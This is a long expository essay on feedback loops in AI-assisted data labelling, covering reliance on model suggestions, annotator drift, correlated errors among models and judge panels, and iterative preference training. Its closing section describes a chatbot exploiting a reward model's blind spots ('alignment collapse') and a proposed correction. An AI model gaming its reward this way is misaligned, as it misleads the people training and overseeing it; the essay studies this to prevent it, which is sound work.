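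Retraining may make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its labels are correct. Suppose people review every label with a confidence below 0.9, and the model mislabels one kind of comment with a confidence of 0.85 and another with 0.92. People correct the first mistake, but the second enters the training data as though it were certain, so the next model will probably make it with even greater confidence.

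Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues found some evidence of this in classifiers that detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026). Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since the language models had labelled more than six times as many comments as the people had. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more accurate overall in three of four comparisons, so training on model labels can reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to find.

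Both language models made systematic errors on comments about border control. GPT-5.2 flagged these comments 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 flagged them 55 points more often. Few comments were about this topic, so the errors had little effect on the overall scores, and a developer who looked only at those scores would miss the problem.

Reviewing the least confident items is still an efficient way to find errors. In the data of Jain and colleagues, the 280 low-confidence sentences contained about 110 of the AI rater's mistakes, while a random sample of 280 would have contained about 34. But the comparison of the two ways to halve the errors is a reason for caution, because selective review, like a stricter threshold, removes mistakes near the model's borderline and leaves the confident ones uncorrected. A smaller number of corrections spread across all the data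 could do more to stop the next model from learning the confident mistakes, though none of these studies compared the two review policies over repeated retraining.

Some projects review both low-confidence answers and a random sample. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help build reference answers about clinical trials. Experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all of the 24. A random check can reveal confident mistakes, but finding no errors in a sample of 24 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% among the unreviewed answers.

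## When reliance grows or annotators' own judgments move

In the simple loop, the adoption weight and the annotators' unaided judgments stay the same from round to round, but both can change. People usually decide how far to trust a tool from its record, and the most convenient record in a labelling project is how closely the finished labels match the suggestions. That match improves when annotators rely on the model more. Suppose a model's scores differ from unaided scores by 2 points on average. If annotators move halfway toward each suggestion, the finished labels differ from the suggestions by 1 point on average. If their manager then tells them that the model is usually within a point, and they start moving three quarters of the way, the difference falls to half a point. A modest adoption weight could climb toward 1 this way even if the model's accuracy doesn't change.

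### A house price that confirms itself

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, work out where such a climb would end. Their example is Zillow, a property website that shows an estimated value for each home and a range around it. Buyers and sellers see the estimate before they agree on a price, and Zillow uses recent sale prices to update its estimates.

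In their model, a seller's final valuation is a mixture of her own guess and the displayed estimate. The weight on the estimate plays the part of the adoption weight, and she sets it by comparing two errors:

*a* = *S* / (*S* + *R*)

Here *S* is the average squared error of sellers' own guesses, and *R* is the average squared error that the platform reports for its estimates. This is a sensible way to combine two independent guesses. But the platform can't observe what a home is really worth, so it calculates *R* from the difference between its estimates and the sale prices. If the sale price has already moved a fraction *a* of the way toward the estimate, only 1 − *a* of the difference remains. Ignoring some small terms,

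*R* = (1 − *a*)² × *R₀*

where *R₀* is the error the platform would report if nobody had seen the estimates.

Malik and Manzoor give an example with million-dollar homes, in which sellers' guesses are typically off by $10,000 and the platform's estimates by $20,000, so *R₀* is four times *S*. Sellers first give the estimate a weight of 0.2. That shrinks the reported error, which raises the weight to 0.28, and this repeats until the weight reaches 0.5. The platform then reports a typical error of $10,000, although its actual typical error is still almost $19,000. If *R₀* is only twice *S*, the weight goes from 0.33 to 0.53, 0.69, 0.84 and 0.95, and approaches 1.

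This is because, when the two equations are combined, the weight stops changing only if *a* = 1 or *a*(1 − *a*) = *S*/*R₀*. Since *a*(1 − *a*) is at most a quarter, the weight cannot settle at partial reliance if *R₀* is less than four times *S*. Full reliance is then the only possible end point, even for a platform whose typical error is nearly twice the sellers' own. Worse models can also end at full reliance. If *R₀* is five times *S*, a weight that starts at zero settles at 0.28, but anything that pushes it above 0.72, such as an advertising campaign, makes it rise to 1.

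At full reliance, every home sells for its estimate, and the next estimate is an average of such sales. What buyers would otherwise have paid no longer affects prices, so if a neighbourhood falls out of fashion, its prices don't respond. Malik and Manzoor conclude that prices become random with respect to underlying value, too high for some homes and too low for others. Their equations support this conclusion less well than they support the claim that the reported error collapses. The formula for the real error treats mistakes on similar homes as independent, so most of them average out, but a mistake shared by a whole neighbourhood would not.

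### What the housing data support

To measure reliance, Malik and Manzoor used home sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Zillow revises its past estimates when it upgrades its algorithm, so the researchers could identify homes whose estimate at listing was too high or too low compared with the revised one. They matched two groups of similar homes, one with estimates averaging 7.1% too high and the other 7.1% too low. The first group sold for 2.2% more, so about 15% of an error in the estimate reached the sale price. This share was around 10% for expensive homes and 50% for the cheapest. Sale prices also affected the estimates. A 1% rise in the average sale price of comparable homes raised a home's estimate by 0.66–0.83%.

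Both halves of the loop therefore exist. The data do not show reliance rising or prices diverging from value, and Malik and Manzoor say that the data don't confirm the model's mechanism or findings. A rough comparison also counts against the predicted end state. Zillow's average error against sale prices was about 4% in early 2021, while homeowners' own errors were 5–16% in older surveys that Malik and Manzoor cite. By the formula, people should end up relying fully on an estimate that accurate, but measured reliance was 15%. The market may still have been moving toward full reliance, but it seems more likely that people give the estimate much less weight than they should under the formula.

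Malik and Manzoor model such caution with a trust factor that multiplies the weight. In the example where *R₀* is twice *S*, if sellers give the estimate half the recommended weight, reliance settles at about 0.23 instead of 1. Sellers who understand the loop and know the estimate's real error can also stop reliance from reinforcing itself, but other people's reliance still contaminates the estimates they see.

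The feedback loop in housing is also limited because overpriced homes don't sell. Malik and Manzoor expect a persistent error to destroy trust eventually, and they simulate markets in which overconfidence builds up and collapses in cycles. A labelling project has no buyer who can refuse a wrong label. An annotator can confirm bad suggestions for months without consequences for herself, and she can't tell how much to discount the model's apparent accuracy unless somebody has checked it against blind labels.

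### Errors that shrink or spread

Apparent accuracy doesn't always improve when people use a model's predictions. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) study how the differences between a model's predictions and the current data change as the model retrains. In the simplest case, each difference after *t* rounds is its original size divided by a number ψₜ. The differences shrink to zero if ψₜ grows without limit, grow without limit if ψₜ falls to zero, and stay about the same size if ψₜ levels off. Their theorem is more general, requiring only an upper limit of this form on how the differences are distributed rather than exact rescaling.

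The test used linear models and 2,000 synthetic records. At each step, the simulation took one record and, with probability *p*, replaced its true outcome with a value near the model's prediction. The setting *s* controlled how widely these values scattered around the prediction. When the simulation always copied the prediction exactly (*p* = 1, *s* = 0), the differences shrank toward zero. When it always replaced the outcome but with wide scatter (*p* = 1, *s* = 3), the differences spread, because the scatter was proportional to the model's error and each round of noisy data made the next model's error larger. With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9, the differences stayed roughly constant.

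In the spreading case, annotators would react to suggestions so erratically that their labels would become noisier than the model's own errors. A developer would probably notice, since the model's measured accuracy would fall. The shrinking case is more dangerous because it looks like success. Veprikov and colleagues measure the differences against data that already contain the model's predictions, so a difference of zero shows only that its new predictions match its earlier ones.

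The settings *p* and *s* stay fixed during a simulation, so trust does not grow in this model. But under Malik and Manzoor's rule for setting the weight, the shrinking case would raise reliance further. The theorem is also hard to use as a warning, because its condition concerns how the errors behave over time instead of how a team organizes its labelling. A developer would have to track the errors for several rounds to learn which case applied.

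### Whether people come to rely on a model more

Annotators may come to rely more on a model just by using it, even if nobody tells them how accurate it is. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or more light cells. A fictitious AI system suggested answers that were right for most images but always wrong for those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

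In the third experiment, with 197 participants, people who had not yet seen any suggestions misclassified only 7% of the 40/60 images. Those who began with the suggestions misclassified 37%, and they made more of these errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. Their adoption weight for the wrong suggestions was about 0.3, by the formula for separating influence from agreement. Most participants (81%) said they had noticed mistakes in the system's suggestions.

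Reliance doesn't always rise. The German students in Beck and colleagues' study accepted suggestions at a steady rate. Fatigue could explain part of the increase in reliance among Vicente and Matute's participants, who had to inspect one grid of coloured cells after another.

The evidence is mixed on whether visible mistakes reduce trust. In *Bias in the Loop*, errors on the first three screens of pre-filled emissions data had no meaningful effect on how annotators treated the next seven tables. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which people who saw a system fail at the start followed its advice less. An annotator who notices a mistake may treat it as a single bad suggestion rather than a reason to check the others.

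Explicit warnings had a larger effect in the first experiment of the 2026 paper, in which 175 students did the same cell-counting task. While the suggestions were available, students who had read beforehand that 20% of them were wrong misclassified 13% of the 40/60 images, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read nothing about accuracy. The uninformed students made more errors as they went on, while the error rate of those warned that 20% were wrong stayed about the same.

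Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated the system's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the 27% estimated by students who had read the warning. So the warning didn't work by improving people's estimates, and the uninformed students seem to have known how often the system was wrong without acting on it. In a later experiment, a general warning didn't cancel the influence of the suggestions, since people who received both still made more errors than people who worked alone.

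### When the baseline moves

As annotators rely more on a model's suggestions, those suggestions influence their labels more. The model can also change annotators' own judgments, and then it influences even the labels they assign without seeing its suggestions.

Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments show this happening within a single session. When the researchers switched off the suggestions in the third experiment, participants still misclassified 33% of the 40/60 images, down only slightly from 37% with the suggestions. They may have needed time to return to careful inspection, or learned a new rule. Their responses to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells suggest that they learned a rule. The AI system had made no suggestions for such images, yet people who had used it assigned 74% of them to the category it had wrongly suggested for the 40/60 images, compared with 53% among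 people who had not used it yet. The carry-over was smaller in the second experiment, where errors on the 40/60 images fell from 35% to 18% once the suggestions stopped.

This can make a control group misleading. In the third experiment, the adoption weight is about 0.3 when fresh annotators provide the baseline. If a developer instead withdrew the suggestions from annotators who had been using them and took their new labels as the baseline, the same formula would give about 0.06. The model would appear to have almost no influence because its earlier suggestions had already changed those annotators' own judgments.

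Asking for an answer before showing the suggestion doesn't prevent this kind of drift. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad and half more happy, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer to each set, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers, 50.7% in the first block with the network, and 61.4% in the last.

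Noise in the labels helps explain why the network exaggerated the bias. When Glickman and Sharot gave it accurate labels with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", it reproduced the 3 points. When they gave it random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because the tilt was the only pattern to learn. People who learned from other people's answers showed no such amplification, and participants who thought the network was a person drifted less. An accurate system improved people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of people whose judgments had changed.

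The simple loop can show what might follow if one did. Suppose that in each round the annotators' own judgment moves a fraction *b* of the way toward the model. The gap between them then follows

*gₜ₊₁* = (*a* − *b*) × *gₜ* + *e*

and settles at *e*/(1 − *a* + *b*). With an adoption weight of 0.5, a learning error of 3 points and *b* = 0.1, that is 5 points, less than the 6 points when the annotators don't change. But there is no longer a fixed point. The annotators keep moving half a point per round, and the model stays 5 points ahead of them. If they began by choosing the longer answer half the time, then after 20 rounds they choose it about 60% of the time unaided, and the model about 65%. Comparing the model with the same annotators' blind labels would reveal only a small, stable gap.

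Even without a learning error, a 20-point error in the first model permanently shifts the annotators' judgment by about 3 points. If their judgment were fixed, the error would fade completely. Outside experience can limit the drift. If it pulls annotators back toward their original judgment as strongly as the model draws them away, the drift in the first example stops with the annotators 6 points from where they began and the model 12.

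A moving baseline can also be an improvement. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an article from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, describes a clinician, Rickard, who began to anticipate the outputs of a model for children with hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidney) while the model was still in a silent trial. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%. SickKids calls the effect *induced belief revision* and says it can come from collecting and labelling data as well as from repeated exposure to a model.

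This evidence comes from one clinician, with no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Still, it suggests that a silent trial can change how staff behave. The hospital can check whether fewer scans harmed any children. A developer whose annotators have come to prefer longer answers has no similar test, and can't easily tell whether they learned to value completeness or just got used to the model's style.

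### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the argument from annotators to all chatbot users. They suggest that people and language models can reinforce one another's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. An AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. Because the result already reflects their own evidence, people count that evidence twice. The system then learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the double counting grows.

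Suppose a system gives each of *N* − 1 people's beliefs a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and do not if it is greater. Above 1, the loop multiplies old evidence faster than new measurements arrive, so early chance errors become permanent. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

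The level of trust needed for lock-in is this low only because the system adds up everyone's confidence. If it instead gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, it would report only as much confidence as one average person, and lock-in would require people to trust it more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

In a simulation, 100 agents run by a small GPT model discussed contested topics with an "authority" that summarized their own views. Their opinions converged near one extreme or the other. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence during the discussion.

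The real-world evidence is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 ChatGPT conversations and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their beliefs.

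Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that checkable facts and training signals that don't come from people both work against lock-in. Their effect should be strong when annotators label program bugs or arithmetic and weak when they compare the tone of two answers. A developer who treats each new batch of preference labels as independent confirmation of the last makes the same mistake as the people in the mathematical model.

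## Errors that the assisting model and the trained model share

A developer who doesn't want a model to learn from its own suggestions can show annotators a different model's suggestions. In the simple loop, this keeps a learning error from building up, because retraining no longer changes the suggestions. If the assisting model's judgments differ from the unaided annotators' by *s* points, the trained model's differ by *a* × *s* + *e*. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *e*, the learning error, is 3 points. A model that assisted with its own training labels would end up favouring long answers by 30 points more than unaided annotators do. If a different model assists and rates length as the annotators do, the gap is only 3 points. But if that model overrates long answers by 30 points, the gap is 30 points again.

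Suppose a hospital is training a detector that mistakes harmless reflections in retinal photographs for lesions. If another company's detector ignores the reflections, the disagreement gives the ophthalmologist a reason to look closely. If the other detector also marks them, nothing prompts a closer look, and the reflections can enter the training data as lesions.

Some projects use agreement between two models to decide what people review. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models find mistakes in reasoning about audio, two language models label the steps of each piece of reasoning as correct or incorrect. Two people then label every piece on which the models disagree, but only spot-check those on which the models agree. In the spot checks, the two reviewers reached over 95% agreement on where the errors were, which the paper takes as a sign that the models' agreement is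 reliable. But agreement between the reviewers doesn't by itself show that the models were right. If the reviewers could see the models' labels, they may have agreed partly because they saw the same suggestions.

Even when a separate model suggests the labels, the trained model comes to share some of its errors as the loop runs, because each mistaken suggestion that annotators accept becomes a training label. If the assisting model is wrong on 5% of cases and annotators accept half of those mistakes, a trained model that learns its labels well will share errors with the assisting model on about 2.5% of cases, even if the two had no errors in common at the start.

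### How often both models accept a false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models make the same mistake when they judge the same claims. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, knowing where one model fails is no help in predicting where the other does. The share of false claims that both accept is

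*p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

The product *p₁p₂* is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation. The total can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because a model can't share a mistake that it doesn't make. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | False claims that both models accept | Errors of the more accurate model that disagreement exposes |
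|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.69 (the maximum at these error rates) | 5% | 0% |

The number of errors the two models share can vary tenfold while each model's accuracy stays the same. A developer who knows only the two accuracies therefore can't tell whether the second model would catch most of the first model's errors or almost none of them.

*Double Triangle Annotation* assumes that the errors of its two models are independent. Its system for labelling historical documents automatically accepts an entry if both models read it identically. The models' error rates are 8.7% and 4.4%, and the paper multiplies them to conclude that at most 0.4% of entries contain an undetected error. If the correlation between their errors were 0.28, both models would be wrong on 2.0% of entries, five times as many. Some of those errors would still be detected, because two wrong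 readings of a name often differ. But two models that both get a yes-or-no label wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The paper also suggests pairing text-recognition software with a language model that can read images, so that the two fail in different ways.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might converge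 on those too.

When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. On HuggingFace, having the same developer raised this agreement rate by an estimated 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their joint errors, and two that were both one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. Having the same developer added only 2 points. So replacing a strong assisting model with an equally strong one from a rival company may do little to make its errors more independent of the trained model's.

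Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

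CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Accurate models often agree just by being right, so CAPA adjusts observed agreement for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the probability that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would choose the same option if they spread their wrong answers evenly. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

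Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study judge models. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key, and they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The pattern held for every judge after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Annotators who are shown such verdicts may therefore see too much approval of a similar model's answers, and the same preference can inflate test scores for models similar to the judge.

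Models also gained less from another model's labels on tasks where the two were already similar. The researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks, with no human review. On average, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the smaller model's own accuracy was only 79.2%. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the models, so much of the raw relationship may reflect that difference.

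The test cases help explain the gains. Goel and colleagues compared the trained model with a version of the larger model that had learned from correct labels. When that version was right and the smaller model was wrong, the trained model was right 72% of the time, so it had not just copied the smaller model's mistakes. When only the smaller model was right, the trained model was right 42% of the time, which suggests that it had also learned things from the smaller model that correct labels didn't teach. Neither benefit is possible if the two models fail on the same cases.

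More capable models may share more errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on a public leaderboard and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that testing for a causal effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

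### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a model from another family reduces shared errors. They had 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. They obtained verdicts by asking the model whether a claim was true and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They also obtained verdicts by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) to predict whether a claim is true.

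With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only a little lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for models from the same family and 0.35 for models from different families, while the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

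The formula shows why the benefit was so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Cutting their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated partner accepts 26% of false claims, that share is back at 9.8%. Something like this happened in the experiment, because two of the families each contained only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers removed those two models, the mixed pairs did no worse with either probe, but the improvement was still at most about one point.

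Individual pairs varied much more, with joint acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair on a few hundred labelled cases than by checking which companies made the models.

Probes reduced shared errors. Both models' probes accepted the same 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' ordinary answers when the researchers adjusted those to say "true" equally often. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Still, the two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes.

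These results may not carry over directly to a labelling project. The models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, and they judged fixed claims rather than answers that one of them had written. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors would be more correlated if the models judged such answers, which would be closer to the labelling loop.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring joint acceptance normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the true rate of shared errors can't be lower.

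Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, although the real rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a *flip*. A flip is consistent, so it can't be distinguished from a correct answer without labels.

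More unlabelled data won't close this gap, because if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts would be the same whether "larger" was true or false. The floor also misses the largest share of errors in the models that a developer would most like to use. A model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its errors are flips. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes", the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' ordinary answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for between 5% and 77%.

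A developer could adapt this check to preference labels by asking two models whether answer A is better than answer B, then whether B is better than A. If one answer is better and both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But two models that consistently pick the longer answer would never contradict themselves, so the floor would be zero however much they overrated length.

### Nine judges and two votes

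If two models fail together too often, a larger panel might seem safer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence pair, the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey research:

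effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

When the errors of nine judges have a correlation of 0.391, they average out only about as well as those of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, while Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would reach about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% and the average judge about 67.5%, so the panel is still useful to a developer who lacks the reference labels to identify the best judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

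Here too, using judges from different model families helped little, since judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. When the judges chose the better of two answers, the task closest to preference labelling, the nine of them provided as much information as 1.99 independent votes. Averaging several reward models' scores has the same limit if their errors are correlated.

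Even the average correlation can understate how often all the models in a panel fail together. Imagine three models and four equally common kinds of case. In one arrangement, all three models fail on the first kind and a different one fails on each of the others. In another, none fails on the first kind and a different pair fails on each of the others. Either way, each model is wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. Yet all three fail together on a quarter of the cases in the first arrangement and never in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could get those problems right. That is 5.2% of the problems, while an estimate based on the models' pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%.

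Discussion between models can make shared errors harder to notice. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that can only be guessed roughly. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the error common to its members essentially unchanged. An annotator could therefore infer little about accuracy from the near-unanimity of the final answers.

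### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models may also give the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for such mistakes in seven benchmarks. They flagged questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the key. GPT-5.4, after weighing other models' arguments, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. If all these models shared a misconception, this check could wrongly count it as an error in the key. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the same pattern can appear when the key is correct. On a few difficult science questions written and checked by experts, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. The models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish this from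 a bad key.

Wrong answer keys probably explain only a minority of shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions, but removing these changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Different models' errors were still correlated at 0.60–0.69 after the researchers also allowed for a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were more correlated on simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes than on the dataset with the most labelling mistakes. Chen's 17 problems are more suspect, since a wrong key or a grading program that rejects an unusual format would make every model fail.

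Difficulty is harder to rule out. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 human labels for each sentence pair. These labels had nothing in common except the item itself, yet ten of them were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. So difficulty alone can reduce a panel's number of independent votes by about half.

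Item difficulty doesn't seem to account for all of the loss among models. Kohli found that human disagreement about each item explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But Kohli's test measures difficulty for people, and a sentence that people find easy may still mislead every language model.

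The cause of such traps is unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared chatbots with Jev, the commercial labelling model that Ibrahim and Zaki also tested. The chatbots repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper lists several possible reasons (overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions, similar training, and disagreement among the human raters) but says that its data can't separate them.

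The cause of an apparent shared error determines whether human review would help. If the answer key is wrong and the models are right, accepting their shared answer improves the labels. If the question is as hard for people as for models, a reviewer may well make the same mistake. Review is most valuable on cases that are hard for models but easy for people, but a project that reviews only disagreements will miss those cases when the models give the same wrong answer.

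Even a careful audit of preference labels may not settle whether the annotator or the models were wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference labels, and used models from three providers to decide which suspicious labels were errors. Other models rejected the human label on 73–83% of the confirmed errors, and on 87–95% when all three arbitrating models had agreed. Many of those labels may well have been careless clicks, but models with a shared bias toward thorough answers would produce the same result. If an annotator preferred two sentences about dense bread to a list of nine causes, the audit would then count that choice as a labelling error.

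## Preference training and models that reward themselves

A chatbot writes the answers that annotators compare, whereas in most of the loops above, the items to be labelled came from outside the model, like the retinal photographs. The chatbot can therefore influence both the suggestions annotators see and the items they judge. The annotators' comparisons train a reward model, the reward model trains the chatbot, and the new chatbot writes the answers for the next round.

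Suppose annotators have confirmed so many verdicts favoring the longer answer that the reward model now gives longer answers slightly higher scores. Training the chatbot against this reward model makes its answers longer, and the next annotator who gets the bread question compares a list of nine causes with a list of twelve.

Training also makes the reward model's errors matter more than their average size suggests. It selects answers with high scores, which can come from real quality or from overrating, so errors that cancel out over all possible answers don't cancel out over the selected ones. Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to a question, and both their real quality and the reward model's error typically vary by one point. The highest-scoring answer will score about two points above average but will be only about one point better than average. If all eight answers are equally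 good, its whole lead of about 1.4 points is error.

### Alignment collapse

Annotators can mark down overrated answers, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining on these corrections can come too late. By the time the reward model has lowered its scores for one kind of answer, the chatbot has shifted to another kind that few labels cover. They call the resulting cycle, in which the chatbot exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on its answers reinforces the errors, *alignment collapse*. Their analysis assumes accurate feedback, so collapse can happen even if annotators never see a model's label suggestions.

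Standard training treats the reward model as fixed while the chatbot learns. But the chatbot's present answers become the reward model's next training data. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the chatbot) moves first and a follower (the reward model) responds. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training should change the chatbot, then has two parts:

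full gradient = gradient with the reward model held fixed + steering term

The steering term is the effect of the present answers on the future reward model, and standard training leaves it out. In a simplified version with squared error, including it changes the reward for each answer by an amount proportional to

−(*r* − *U*) × *s*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *U* is the answer's true value, and *s* measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer loses some of its reward, because the next retraining will lower its score anyway, and an underrated answer gains.

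The proposed correction, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), restores this term. Nobody knows *U* in practice, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If that update lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably overrated that answer.

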